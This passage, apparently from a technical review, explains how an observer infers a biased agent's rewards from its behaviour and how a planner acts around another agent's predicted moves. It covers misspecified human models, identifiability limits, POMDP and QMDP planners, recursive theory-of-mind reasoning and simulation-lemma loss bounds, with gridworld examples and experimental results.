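In one example, an agent moves across a five-by-five grid of ice with holes in it. It loses ten points if it falls into a hole, and each move has a one-in-five chance of sending it sideways. Two cells, one near and one distant, hold rewards worth between zero and four points. An agent that plans no more than four steps ahead cannot take the distant reward into account, so it heads for the near one. An observer that assumes the agent is noisy-rational infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, because a noisy-rational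 agent would head for the near reward only if that were true. A makes the same mistake about the nearest-fruit agent in the corridor.

An observer that knows about the short-sightedness can learn more from such an agent than from a rational one. In another example on the same grid, the far reward is worth four points and the near one either one or nothing. A rational agent makes the detour to the far reward in both cases, so its path doesn't reveal the value of the near one. An agent that plans five steps ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth one point. In the random problems, every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting at which an observer with the correct model, given enough moves, learned more than it could from a rational agent.

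Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. An observer watched a driver that wanted to merge into another lane and had to infer which of four levels matched how much the driver valued speed. Identifying the level required 1.386 nats of information. The observer gained only 0.004 nats from a driver that planned seven steps ahead, because that driver behaved much the same at all four levels. It gained 0.696 nats from a driver that planned three steps ahead, because that driver left the road to overtake if it valued speed enough.

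Random mistakes can be informative too. A perfectly rational B standing halfway between the fruits would take the pear every time, whether it was slightly or vastly better than the apple. A noisy-rational B would take the apple more often when the difference was smaller, so A could work out the difference from how often B chose the apple over many trips.

The observer needs a precise model of the bias to get the full benefit, but a rough one was often enough to beat the noisy-rational assumption. In many of the tests, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better. So did one that confused two forms of short-sightedness, heavy discounting of future rewards and a fixed planning horizon. But the observed agents had only one bias each, whereas people have several, and psychologists have probably not discovered them all.

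### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward function or a very wrong one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen. In their analysis, the observer picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under its model. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the agent's true policy. The divergence is zero if the model and the policy give every action the same probability, and it grows as the model assigns too little probability to what the agent does.

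Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to push a lever. For any record of actions, any model and any limit on the model's error, however small, they can construct an agent that stays within that limit in every state but badly misleads the observer. The squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is then more than half the largest distance possible.

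An observer can infer the wrong desire even if its model of the agent's behaviour is wrong only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In one example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines its reward: low numbers earn more when θ is near 0, and high numbers earn more when θ is near 1. The agent is noisy-rational, as the observer assumes, except that when θ is near 0 it greatly overvalues numbers in a tiny interval ending at 1. If θ is near 0 and the only recorded choice is 1, the observer wrongly infers that θ is near 1. The interval can be so small that the observer's model is almost exactly right overall, but the only recorded action falls inside it.

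The positive result rules out such agents with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues also assume that the behaviour would be enough to identify the true reward parameters if the observer had the right model. The expected error then has a limit:

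$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\,\big]$$

Here θ* and π* are the agent's true reward parameters and policy, θ̃ is the observer's estimate, and π̃ is the observer's model. The constant *c* reflects how strongly the agent's behaviour depends on its rewards. When the behaviour hardly changes with the rewards, as with the far-sighted driver, *c* is small and the limit is loose. The limit applies to the square of the distance and is proportional to the model's error, so the error has to fall to a quarter to halve the limit on the distance itself.

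The assumption fails in a simple three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues found, even though it sounds natural that if B already prefers pears, making them more valuable should not send it to the apple. In that grid, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also derived limits for agents that are short-sighted or have false beliefs about how their actions work, but these are too loose to be much use in practice. In the gridworlds used in their experiments, the limit on the model's error is at least 75,000 times the error in the agent's beliefs about what its moves do. The experiments are better evidence. The agent could stop at a nearby cell worth one point or go on past lava to a goal worth three, and 30 per cent of its moves went astray. Some agents underestimated that risk and favoured the goal too much, while short-sighted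 ones favoured the nearby cell too much. The observer inferred the value of the goal while assuming neither bias. The error in the inferred value grew more slowly than the error in the observer's model, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in the inferred value.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the observer has to infer where the pad is. Ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a network to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed more and more of the imitation network into the observer's model, and the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This was a favourable test, because each addition brought the model closer to the policy it was supposed to match. Someone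 who improves a model by guessing at people's biases does not have that policy to work towards, and may correct one error while leaving a larger one.

The two studies are compatible. Chan and colleagues compared the noisy-rational model with agents that were often very different from it, and Hong and colleagues' limit allows a large reward error when the model error is large. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed roughly the right bias, its inferences were usually much better, as the limit would suggest. So if A gets B's step cost slightly wrong, this should do little harm. It is a much bigger error for A to assume that B weighs costs when B simply takes the nearest fruit.

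The type of error matters as well as its size. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who assumes the wrong β in the noisy-rational model infers rewards that are all too large or too small by the same factor, which doesn't change how they rank the agent's possible policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to extend its guarantees to agents whose β differs from the assumed one. But the observer must be able to rescale all the rewards. If A takes the step cost of 0.1 as known, a wrong β distorts the inferred value of the fruits relative to that cost.

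Skalse and Abate also proved that there is no such tolerance for a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions do. Even a tiny error in either can produce a reward function that is about half the maximum possible distance from the true one. This result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' limit for short-sighted agents because the two cover different cases. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function, including those that attach a separate reward to every move between two states, whereas Hong and colleagues assume a set of parameters that behaviour can identify. That assumption is reasonable if the only unknowns are the values of two fruits, but much less so if any move might matter to the agent.

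Another theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that the noisy-rational model can fail after an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent to everything, and Skalse and Abate accept that such agents are probably rare.

### Wrong assumptions about options and beliefs

A model can also be wrong about what the agent could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging stands out, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

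Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four gridworlds with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best path from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's rewards while assuming a different set. They then measured how much worse the robot did than it would have done if it had known the person's real options. The median loss was zero. The average loss was also close to zero as long as the best path was available to the person. It rose to 0.23 points when the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one, and to 2.06 when each set contained paths that the other lacked and only the robot's included the best. The largest loss in that last group was almost 25 points.

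When the robot is wrong about which options a person has, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose the person has only two paths, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the robot wrongly assumes that shorter paths with less lava were available, it infers that the person likes long walks and lava, when the person actually dislikes both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the most harmful combination less likely. However, the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming too many. Doing so is safer only if the best options were actually available to the person.

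False beliefs have much the same effect, as with the pedestrians who avoided places they wrongly believed were closed. If B prefers pears but wrongly thinks that someone has eaten the pear, it will take the apple. An observer that assumes B knows where everything is will then infer that B prefers apples.

Economists who infer preferences from choices have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of machine learning. Without further restrictions, choices do not determine an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount rate all at once, but they can reveal the beliefs if the rewards are already known.

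This works only for beliefs that affected the choices in the record. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer that knows what an AI system is trying to maximise and can see all its decisions and their results. In the paper's example, the system chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both. Someone then proposes to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The system may have either of two beliefs about how blood pressure affects recovery. Both fit everything observed so far, but they favour different treatments for the new patients.

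The observer can still narrow down what the system believes. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the system may believe that the second treatment is anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first for these patients. That is narrower than the full range of −1 to 1, but the observer still can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in the old data.

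### Whether behaviour alone can reveal desires

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem goes deeper than missing data. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which here means whatever process turns an agent's desires into actions, including all its biases. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. In the corridor, all of these would produce B's moves:

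| What B wants | How B decides |
|---|---|
| Pear 5 points, apple 1 point | Walks to the nearest fruit |
| Pear 1 point, apple 1 point | Weighs value against a cost per step |
| 1 point for each move that B in fact makes | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 point for each move that B in fact makes | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule for every situation |

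The moving walkway would distinguish the first two combinations. The last three copy B's policy, so they match B's behaviour in every situation, and no experiment on that behaviour could rule them out. This is worse than the usual ambiguity about rewards, which an observer can reduce by watching a rational agent in more environments.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the agent's policy. The last three rows contain little else, so they are close to the simplest pairs possible. A realistic account of a person needs more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or for wine. Simplicity can't even establish whether the agent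 wants something or wants to avoid it, because reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner minimise it instead hardly lengthens the description.

Some parts of this argument are less certain than others. A simple proof shows that different pairs can produce the same behaviour. The claim about simplicity depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because in a specially designed one the realistic account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are complex, and they support this with informal arguments.

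People infer each other's desires and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. A planner can use such assumptions too. If A assumes that B gets some benefit from fruit and none from a particular sequence of steps, it can dismiss the last three rows. So A needs such an assumption, and no amount of watching B can confirm it.

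Another reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, who calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want to win money, or she may believe from Bob's confidence that his hand is even better and want to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a program, her code could show which. If she wanted money, it would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above one half. If she wanted to flatter Bob, it would estimate the chance from his behaviour and call if it was below one half. But the reader of the code has to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, which is a hard problem when the "code" is a human brain.

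*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known, and training a program on it to infer rewards directly from behaviour. If A offered B five points for a pear and one for an apple, and B still took whichever fruit was nearest, A would know not to infer much from B's choices. A can measure B's biases this way instead of guessing them, but has to assume that B pursues its own desires in the same way as the rewards it is offered. With people, the rewards used for training are also uncertain, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers who ask people what they want have to trust the answers, which may be biased too.

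If A only needs to predict B's moves, it doesn't have to choose between combinations that match B in every situation, because they all make the same predictions. It still has to choose between combinations that match only the few trips it has seen, because they can make different predictions in other situations.

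## Planning around the predicted moves

If A knew B's policy, A would face an ordinary MDP. It could average over B's possible moves to find where each of its own actions may lead:

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_B} \pi(a_B \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, a_B)$$

Here *a* is A's action, *a*_B is B's action and π is B's policy. On the right, *T* gives the probability of the next state *s*′ once both have acted. A averages its rewards in the same way and can then use standard methods to find its best policy. For example, if B wants the apple and steps towards it with probability 0.9, B moves from cell 3 to cell 2 with probability 0.9 and to cell 4 with probability 0.1, whatever A does.

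Usually A has only a policy π_g for each possible goal *g* and a goal posterior *b*(*g*) giving the probability of each goal. B's real goal is then a hidden part of the state, which makes A's problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) describes an exact solution method and several approximations that require less computation.

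### Three planners for an uncertain goal

The fixed-belief planner averages the predictions for the different goals and then plans as if the average were B's real policy:

$$T^{b}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{g} b(g)\; T^{\pi_g}(s' \mid s, a)$$

It keeps *b* the same for the whole plan, so it ignores what A will learn from B's later moves. It also treats B as an agent that picks a new goal before every step. If A thinks B is equally likely to want either fruit, the averaged B goes left or right with probability 0.5 each at every cell. Starting from cell 3, an agent moving this way would need 15 steps on average to reach a fruit, and would reach the apple first 62.5 per cent of the time. The real B needs about four steps if it wants the apple and about six if it wants the pear. A can replan after each of B's moves, using the updated posterior, but every new plan has the same two faults.

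The QMDP planner, a method that Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995, averages values instead of predictions. For each goal, it works out the value *Q*_g of each of A's actions, assuming that A knows the goal and replies to it as well as possible. It then picks the action with the best average:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(s, a)$$

This keeps B's goal constant within each calculation, so B no longer wanders. A can also compute all the *Q*_g in advance. But the number of calculations grows quickly with the number of agents. If there are three other agents with 85 possible goals each, there are over 600,000 combinations.

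QMDP's weakness is that it assumes A will know B's goal from the next step onwards. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that such a planner has no reason to seek information, because it assumes its uncertainty will vanish anyway. The same assumption makes it too optimistic. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that QMDP's estimate is an upper bound on the value any real plan can achieve.

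The full POMDP planner includes the learning in the plan. Its value depends on both the state and the belief:

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \sum_g b(g) \sum_{a_B} \pi_g(a_B \mid s)\Big[R(s,a,a_B) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,a_B)\, V(s', b')\Big]$$

The important term is *b*′, A's posterior after seeing *a*_B. The planner considers every move B might make, what A would conclude from it, and what A would do next. It still ignores the possibility that B's true policy is missing from the list, or that B changes policy during the game.

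The full planner is also very slow. Zhu and Lin compared the methods on a three-by-three grid with two agents, where the other agent used a different shortest-path algorithm from the one the planners assumed. The full planner reached its goal in five steps, QMDP in six and the fixed-belief planner in seven, whether or not it replanned. This is a single example, but the full planner took about two hours to compute, while QMDP took 0.4 seconds.

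### When it pays to watch first

A variant of the corridor shows what the planners that use less computation fail to account for. A now starts outside the corridor, and two separate walled passages, each eight steps long, lead from there, one to each end of the corridor. A can't see B from inside a passage, and B always has its fruit by the time A arrives. If A has chosen the end where the remaining fruit is, it gets the fruit after eight steps. Otherwise it has to walk the length of the corridor to reach it, which takes another eight.

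Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B's more likely goal. Setting off at once then costs, on average,

$$8p + 16(1-p) = 16 - 8p$$

steps. A could instead watch B make one move before choosing a passage. B's first step is towards its real goal with probability 0.9, so if A goes by that step, the average cost is

$$1 + 0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 16 = 9.8$$

Watching therefore takes fewer steps on average when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.775. At even odds it saves 2.2 steps. If A uses the distance heuristic as its prior, which gives the apple a probability of 0.73, setting off immediately takes about 10.2 steps on average, and watching is still slightly better. Above 0.775, A loses more by waiting than it gains from the information. If A can also wait for a second move when the first is unexpected, the limit rises to about 0.795.

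*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected increase in future rewards from gathering information instead of doing something else. Only the full planner estimates this value correctly. The table shows what happens when *p* is 0.6, assuming for simplicity that each planner tracks only its confidence in B's goal.

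| Planner | Its estimate for setting off | Its estimate for watching | Choice | Real average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed belief | 11.2 | 12.2 | Sets off | 11.2 |
| QMDP | 8.8 | 9.0 | Sets off | 11.2 |
| Full POMDP | 11.2 | 9.8 | Watches | 9.8 |

The fixed-belief planner assumes A will be just as unsure after watching, so it treats waiting as a wasted step. Replanning doesn't help, because A sees nothing in the passage that could change its belief. QMDP assumes A will learn B's goal after one step whatever it does. It therefore estimates that A will need only ten steps after a wrong start: one out, one back and eight to the other fruit. It repeats this mistake at every step inside the passage, so A keeps walking. If A could see B from the passage, QMDP's estimate would be nearly right and A would have no reason to wait.

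*Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that mixes policies instead of values. The agent has to help teammates without knowing which of several tasks they are doing. It models each possible task, including the teammates' behaviour, as a separate POMDP and solves each one in advance. It then chooses its actions at random, weighting each task's policy by that task's probability. In the passages, with a *p* of 0.6, such an agent would follow the policy for the less likely goal 40 per cent of the time, which raises the average number of steps from 11.2 to about 11.8.

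Planners that sample possible futures can also undervalue observation. According to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, they often use too few samples on information-gathering actions because these delay the reward. The planner finds the benefit only if it samples the right sequence of actions after the information arrives.

Zhu and Lin describe "probing actions", which let an agent learn more about the others without making its own path longer. In one of their grids, the planning agent has to go down at a certain point anyway, and the other agent's move at that moment shows which part of the grid it is heading for. The planner can use this clue to choose its next turn only if it updates its initial belief.

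### Thirteen planners on crowded grids

Zhu and Lin's main experiment tested planners on a larger scale. Each agent had to cross a grid to its own goal cell without hitting another agent. The planner controlled one agent and was given the others' positions, but not their goals or how they chose their moves. The settings ranged from two agents on an 8-by-8 grid, with 930 possible states, to 50 agents on a 32-by-32 grid, with about 10¹⁴⁵ states.

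The planners used a simple model of the other agents. For each empty cell, it included the hypothesis that an agent was taking a shortest path to that cell, with a very small chance of a random move. There were 30 hypotheses per agent on the smallest grid and 818 on the largest. At the start, the planners treated all empty cells as equally likely destinations.

Three of the 13 planners did without goal inference:

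- The first took the shortest path to its goal and ignored everyone else.
- The "safe" agent ruled out every action that could lead to a collision, whatever the others did next, and took the best of the remaining ones. It could get stuck for good behind an agent that had stopped in its way.
- The "enhanced safe" agent also treated a neighbour that had stood still for long enough as an obstacle, and walked round it.

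Two more were fixed-belief planners; one planned only once, and the other replanned after every move. Another two used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to respond to beliefs. Two sampled goals for the other agents, computed collision-free paths for all the agents, and followed their own path in that joint plan. The last four searched ahead from the current position and updated their beliefs within the search. They used the trained policy or the joint plans to estimate the value of the positions where the search stopped.

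Each planner faced three groups of other agents. The goal-directed group contained agents that took shortest paths, agents that sometimes moved at random, and safe agents. The chasers sometimes headed for the planning agent instead of their own goals. In self-play, every agent ran the same planner. The score was the number of steps to the goal, but a run with a collision received the maximum, from 32 steps on the smallest grid to 256 on the largest. The table shows average scores for five of the planners, and lower is better. With two agents, "full search" considered every possibility two steps ahead. With four, it looked only one step ahead and sampled the other agents' moves. "Sampled search" looked at a selection of longer futures. A dash means the planner was too slow to test.

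| Agents and company | Ignores others | Safe | Enhanced safe | Full search | Sampled search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, goal-directed | 7.25 | 7.33 | 4.95 | 4.74 | 5.47 |
| 2, chasing | 12.33 | 5.18 | 5.18 | 5.32 | 6.93 |
| 2, self-play | 9.19 | 9.96 | 5.98 | 5.20 | 5.32 |
| 4, goal-directed | 13.40 | 13.53 | 8.44 | 8.26 | 11.71 |
| 4, chasing | 20.89 | 11.43 | 11.76 | 13.65 | 18.54 |
| 4, self-play | 27.42 | 27.45 | 11.59 | 9.56 | 14.04 |
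| 20, goal-directed | 88.45 | 73.92 | 35.52 | – | 56.04 |
| 20, chasing | 96.27 | 40.26 | 40.62 | – | 64.02 |
| 20, self-play | 144.00 | 49.27 | 67.38 | – | – |
| 50, goal-directed | 182.01 | 111.80 | 74.60 | – | 119.26 |
| 50, chasing | 193.73 | 79.42 | 79.84 | – | 132.87 |
| 50, self-play | 256.00 | 76.65 | 209.15 | – | – |

Goal inference helped when the model was roughly right and the problem was small. On the smallest grid, with a goal-directed agent, the fixed-belief planner averaged 6.62 steps when it planned once and 4.76 when it replanned with an updated belief. The shortest path to the goal, ignoring the other agent, averaged 4.16 steps. The enhanced safe agent averaged 4.95, but 500 runs are too few to distinguish that from the best scores. Full search was clearly better than the enhanced safe agent in self-play with four agents.

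In larger crowds, the enhanced safe agent scored far better than the sampled search, both among goal-directed agents and against chasers. The plain safe agent clearly outscored the sampled search only against chasers. Among goal-directed agents, it did worse with 20 agents and slightly better with 50. In that 50-agent case, the enhanced safe agent collided in 13 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for the sampled search and 69 per cent for the agent that ignored everyone. The search planners had too many combinations of moves to consider and too little time to look far ahead. With 20 agents, the sampled search already took about 32 seconds to compute a plan, while the safe agent took 0.005 seconds.

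The goal model fails for chasers because every hypothesis has the other agent walking to a fixed cell, whereas a chaser walks to wherever the planning agent is. Suppose a chaser approaches along a row and the planning agent steps out of the row to avoid it. When the chaser turns to follow, the cells farther along the row, which fitted all its earlier moves, suddenly become very unlikely, and the planner shifts its belief to cells in the new direction. The same thing happens at the next dodge, because no hypothesis allows for the planner's own moves causing the turns.

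As a result, updating the belief barely helped against chasers. On the smallest grid, the fixed-belief planner averaged 5.00 steps if it planned once and 4.96 if it replanned. Zhu and Lin report that keeping the initial belief is sometimes better against chasers. The safe agents don't need a correct model of the other agent, because they prepare for any move it could make. With 50 agents and chasers, the safe agents collided in 21 per cent of runs, compared with 41 per cent for the sampled search.

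The plain safe agent scored better among 20 or 50 agents when some of them chased it than when they only pursued their own goals. This is probably because goal-directed agents stop for good once they reach their goals, and some of them stop in the safe agent's way. Among goal-directed agents on the smallest grid, it did no better than the agent that ignored everyone.

These results depend on the task. The other agents could affect the planning agent only by colliding with it or blocking it, so a rule about collisions covered most of what mattered. The same rule would not help A choose between the apple and the pear. The heavy penalty for collisions also favours caution. Zhu and Lin warn that results can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

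The last row of the table is an exception to the enhanced safe agent's success. When all 50 agents used its rule, it collided in 76 per cent of runs, while the plain safe agent never did. The enhanced safe agent assumes that an agent that has stood still for a while has arrived and will not move again. That is reasonable when the other agents are goal-directed, but another enhanced safe agent may only be waiting for its neighbours to stop moving.

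### When the other agent reacts to the planner

All the planners so far treat B's policy as a fixed part of the world. The policy may depend on where everyone is, but not on what B thinks A will do. Suppose B likes both fruits equally, can see which passage A enters, and leaves the fruit there to A. A could then enter either passage at once and get a fruit in eight steps. A planner that treats B's choice as already settled would first take a step to watch which way B moves, even though A's own move could decide that.

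To plan for such a B, A needs a model of how B models A. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) introduced a general method for this, the interactive POMDP. The planning agent holds beliefs about the physical world and also about the other agent's preferences, abilities and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the planning agent. This could go on for ever, so in practice researchers cut it off at a chosen level. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines what an agent has to consider at each level *l*:

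$$IS_0 = S, \qquad IS_l = S \times M_{l-1}$$

*S* is the set of physical states and *M* is the set of possible models of the other agent. At level 0 an agent considers only the physical world. At level 1 it also considers which kind of level 0 agent it is dealing with, and so on. Each level makes the calculation harder because inference and planning depend on each other, as *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) points out. To infer agent B's goal, agent A has to work out how B would plan, and B's plan depends on what B has inferred about A.

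The lowest level of reasoning has to be simple. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), a level 0 agent assumes that the other agent moves at random and treats those moves as noise. A rule such as "go to the nearest fruit" would also work.

*Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* shows how an extra level of reasoning can help. On a ten-by-ten grid, a yellow robot wants to water a tree. It can move a yellow watering can easily and a red one only with effort. A red robot wants to hinder it. At level 1, the yellow robot assumes that the red one has only physical goals, such as watering a plant. It repeatedly tries to get the yellow can and fails, because it doesn't realise that the red robot will always stop it. At level 2, it considers that the red robot may want to help or hinder it, so it recognises the obstruction and fetches the red can. When the red robot wants to help instead, the level 1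 robot follows it around, while the level 2 robot goes straight to where it can take over the can.

A doesn't have to decide in advance how deeply B reasons. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives each level of reasoning a probability, using a Poisson distribution with mean λ. If λ is 1, levels 0 and 1 each have a probability of 0.37 and level 2 has 0.18. An agent at each level replies to a mixture of the levels below it, and the method uses the QMDP approximation to keep this calculation manageable. A revises λ after watching B for several rounds. If A starts with an estimate of 1, weighted as one observation, and then judges that B played at levels 2, 2 and 1, its new estimate is the average of the four numbers, 1.5. Zhu and colleagues left experiments for later work, so how well the method predicts real agents is unknown.

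Adding levels of reasoning does not correct a bad level 0 model. *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues, 2014) gives an example on a three-by-three grid. Two agents can step to separate cells worth 15 points each, for a total of 30. They can also meet in a cell worth only 10 points each, but meeting doubles their combined reward, for a total of 40. A level 0 agent ignores the other agent and goes for the 15. A level 1 agent predicts this, expects nobody to meet, and goes for its own 15. A level 2 agent predicts that the level 1 agent will do this and makes the same choice. The same reasoning repeats at every higher level, so the team still gets 30.

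Chandrasekaran and colleagues solved this by adding level 0 agents that learn from the team's reward by trial and error, and so can discover that meeting is rewarded. In a three-step version of the grid task, the expected reward rose from 25.7 to as much as 41.9, compared with 43.9 for the best possible team. In a task where two agents have to push a large box together, the expected reward rose from 4.75 to as much as 76.5, out of a possible 85.2.

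An agent that helps a person can lose even more by assuming that the person ignores it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Only the human knows which of two shapes it should be. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human will place one more before the robot places the last. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

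Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and assumes the human builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must put the next block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one is equally likely to put it in either place. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the wide shape, which raises its probability to only one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts a block on top instead, the wide shape is already impossible. So neither move gets the human the wide shape, and this holds whenever the robot's initial probability for it is below one third, however reliably the human acts.

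Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by adding two more levels of reasoning. Their robot assumes that the human anticipates how the simpler robot would interpret each block. A human who wants the tall shape would then put the block on top to leave no doubt, so the robot can conclude that a block at the side means the wide shape. They prove that this one extra round of reasoning is enough for the best possible teamwork if each goal has an action that signals it and the human loses nothing by signalling.

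The more sophisticated robot does worse than the simpler one if it wrongly assumes that people are signalling to it. Suppose people want the wide shape 20 per cent of the time, as the robot expects. If they signal, this robot always builds the right shape, while the simpler one does so 80 per cent of the time. If they ignore the robot and choose at random between equally good places, the simpler robot still succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The more sophisticated one drops to 60 per cent, because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side and get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend it by arguing that it gives the human more control, since the human can now get either shape. To use that control, the human has to know how the robot will interpret each block.

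## What a wrong prediction costs the plan

A wrong prediction of B's moves may do A no harm, or it may set A back by far more than a single step. The loss has a mathematical upper limit, and experiments with simulated teams show how much planners lose in practice.

### A limit on the loss

Suppose A knows the rules of its world, so its only errors are about B. For each state and each of its own actions, A predicts the probability of every possible next state. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any set of next states. If A expects B to go left with probability 0.9 and the true probability is 0.8, the distance is 0.1.

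Let ε be the largest such distance in any state. Suppose also that A's reward at each step lies between 0 and *R*_max and doesn't depend directly on B's move. If A follows the plan that looks best according to its predictions, it loses at most this much compared with the best possible plan:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\,\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The argument has four steps:

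1. No plan can earn more than *R*_max/(1−γ) in total, because it earns at most *R*_max at each step and the discount shrinks later rewards. One next state can therefore be worth at most that much more than another.
2. At a single step, A gives at most ε of the probability to the wrong states. In the worst case, it moves this probability from the worst state to the best, and so misjudges the value of what follows by ε*R*_max/(1−γ). The discount multiplies this by γ, because the next state comes one step later.
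3. A can make such an error at every step. Adding up the discounted errors brings in another factor of 1/(1−γ), so A misjudges the value of any one plan by at most γε*R*_max/(1−γ)².
4. A chooses the plan that looks best. It may have overrated that plan by this amount and underrated the truly best plan by the same amount, which gives the factor of two.

The first three steps are a version of the "simulation lemma", which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma in terms of total variation, with a constant twice as large. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the fourth step to get from the misjudged value of a plan to the loss from choosing it.

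The table shows the limit when the highest possible reward per step is 1.

| Discount γ | Error ε | Most that any plan can earn | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 19.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 198 |

In the second and fourth rows, the limit is higher than the most A could earn, so it is uninformative. The limit also rises steeply for planners that look far ahead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the plan.

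### Why the loss is usually much smaller

The limits in the table are too high partly because they count departures from the predicted course more than once. Events that have already departed from that course cannot depart from it again, so *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) counts only the first departure and derives a limit on the misjudged value that grows more slowly than the prediction error. This lowers the limit in the table's second row from 18 to about 9.5, which is still nearly everything A could earn.

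The formula also uses the largest error in any state, including states A will never reach. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* instead averages the error over the states and actions that the plan would lead to according to the model. A mistaken belief about what B does in a distant corner then hardly matters if the plan never takes A there.

Many prediction errors don't change which action A chooses. In the version of the corridor with two walled passages, A should watch B for one step if the probability of B's more likely goal is below 0.775, and otherwise set off at once. If the true probability is 0.6 and A believes it is 0.7, A still watches and loses nothing. If A believes it is 0.8, A sets off at once and needs 11.2 steps on average instead of 9.8.

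Even an error that changes the decision can do little harm. If the true probability is 0.77 and A believes it is 0.78, A makes the wrong choice but loses only 0.04 steps on average, because the two choices are almost equally good. The formula leaves out all this because it has to hold in every possible world, including one in which each small error makes A choose a much worse plan.

### Wrong models in the pursuit game

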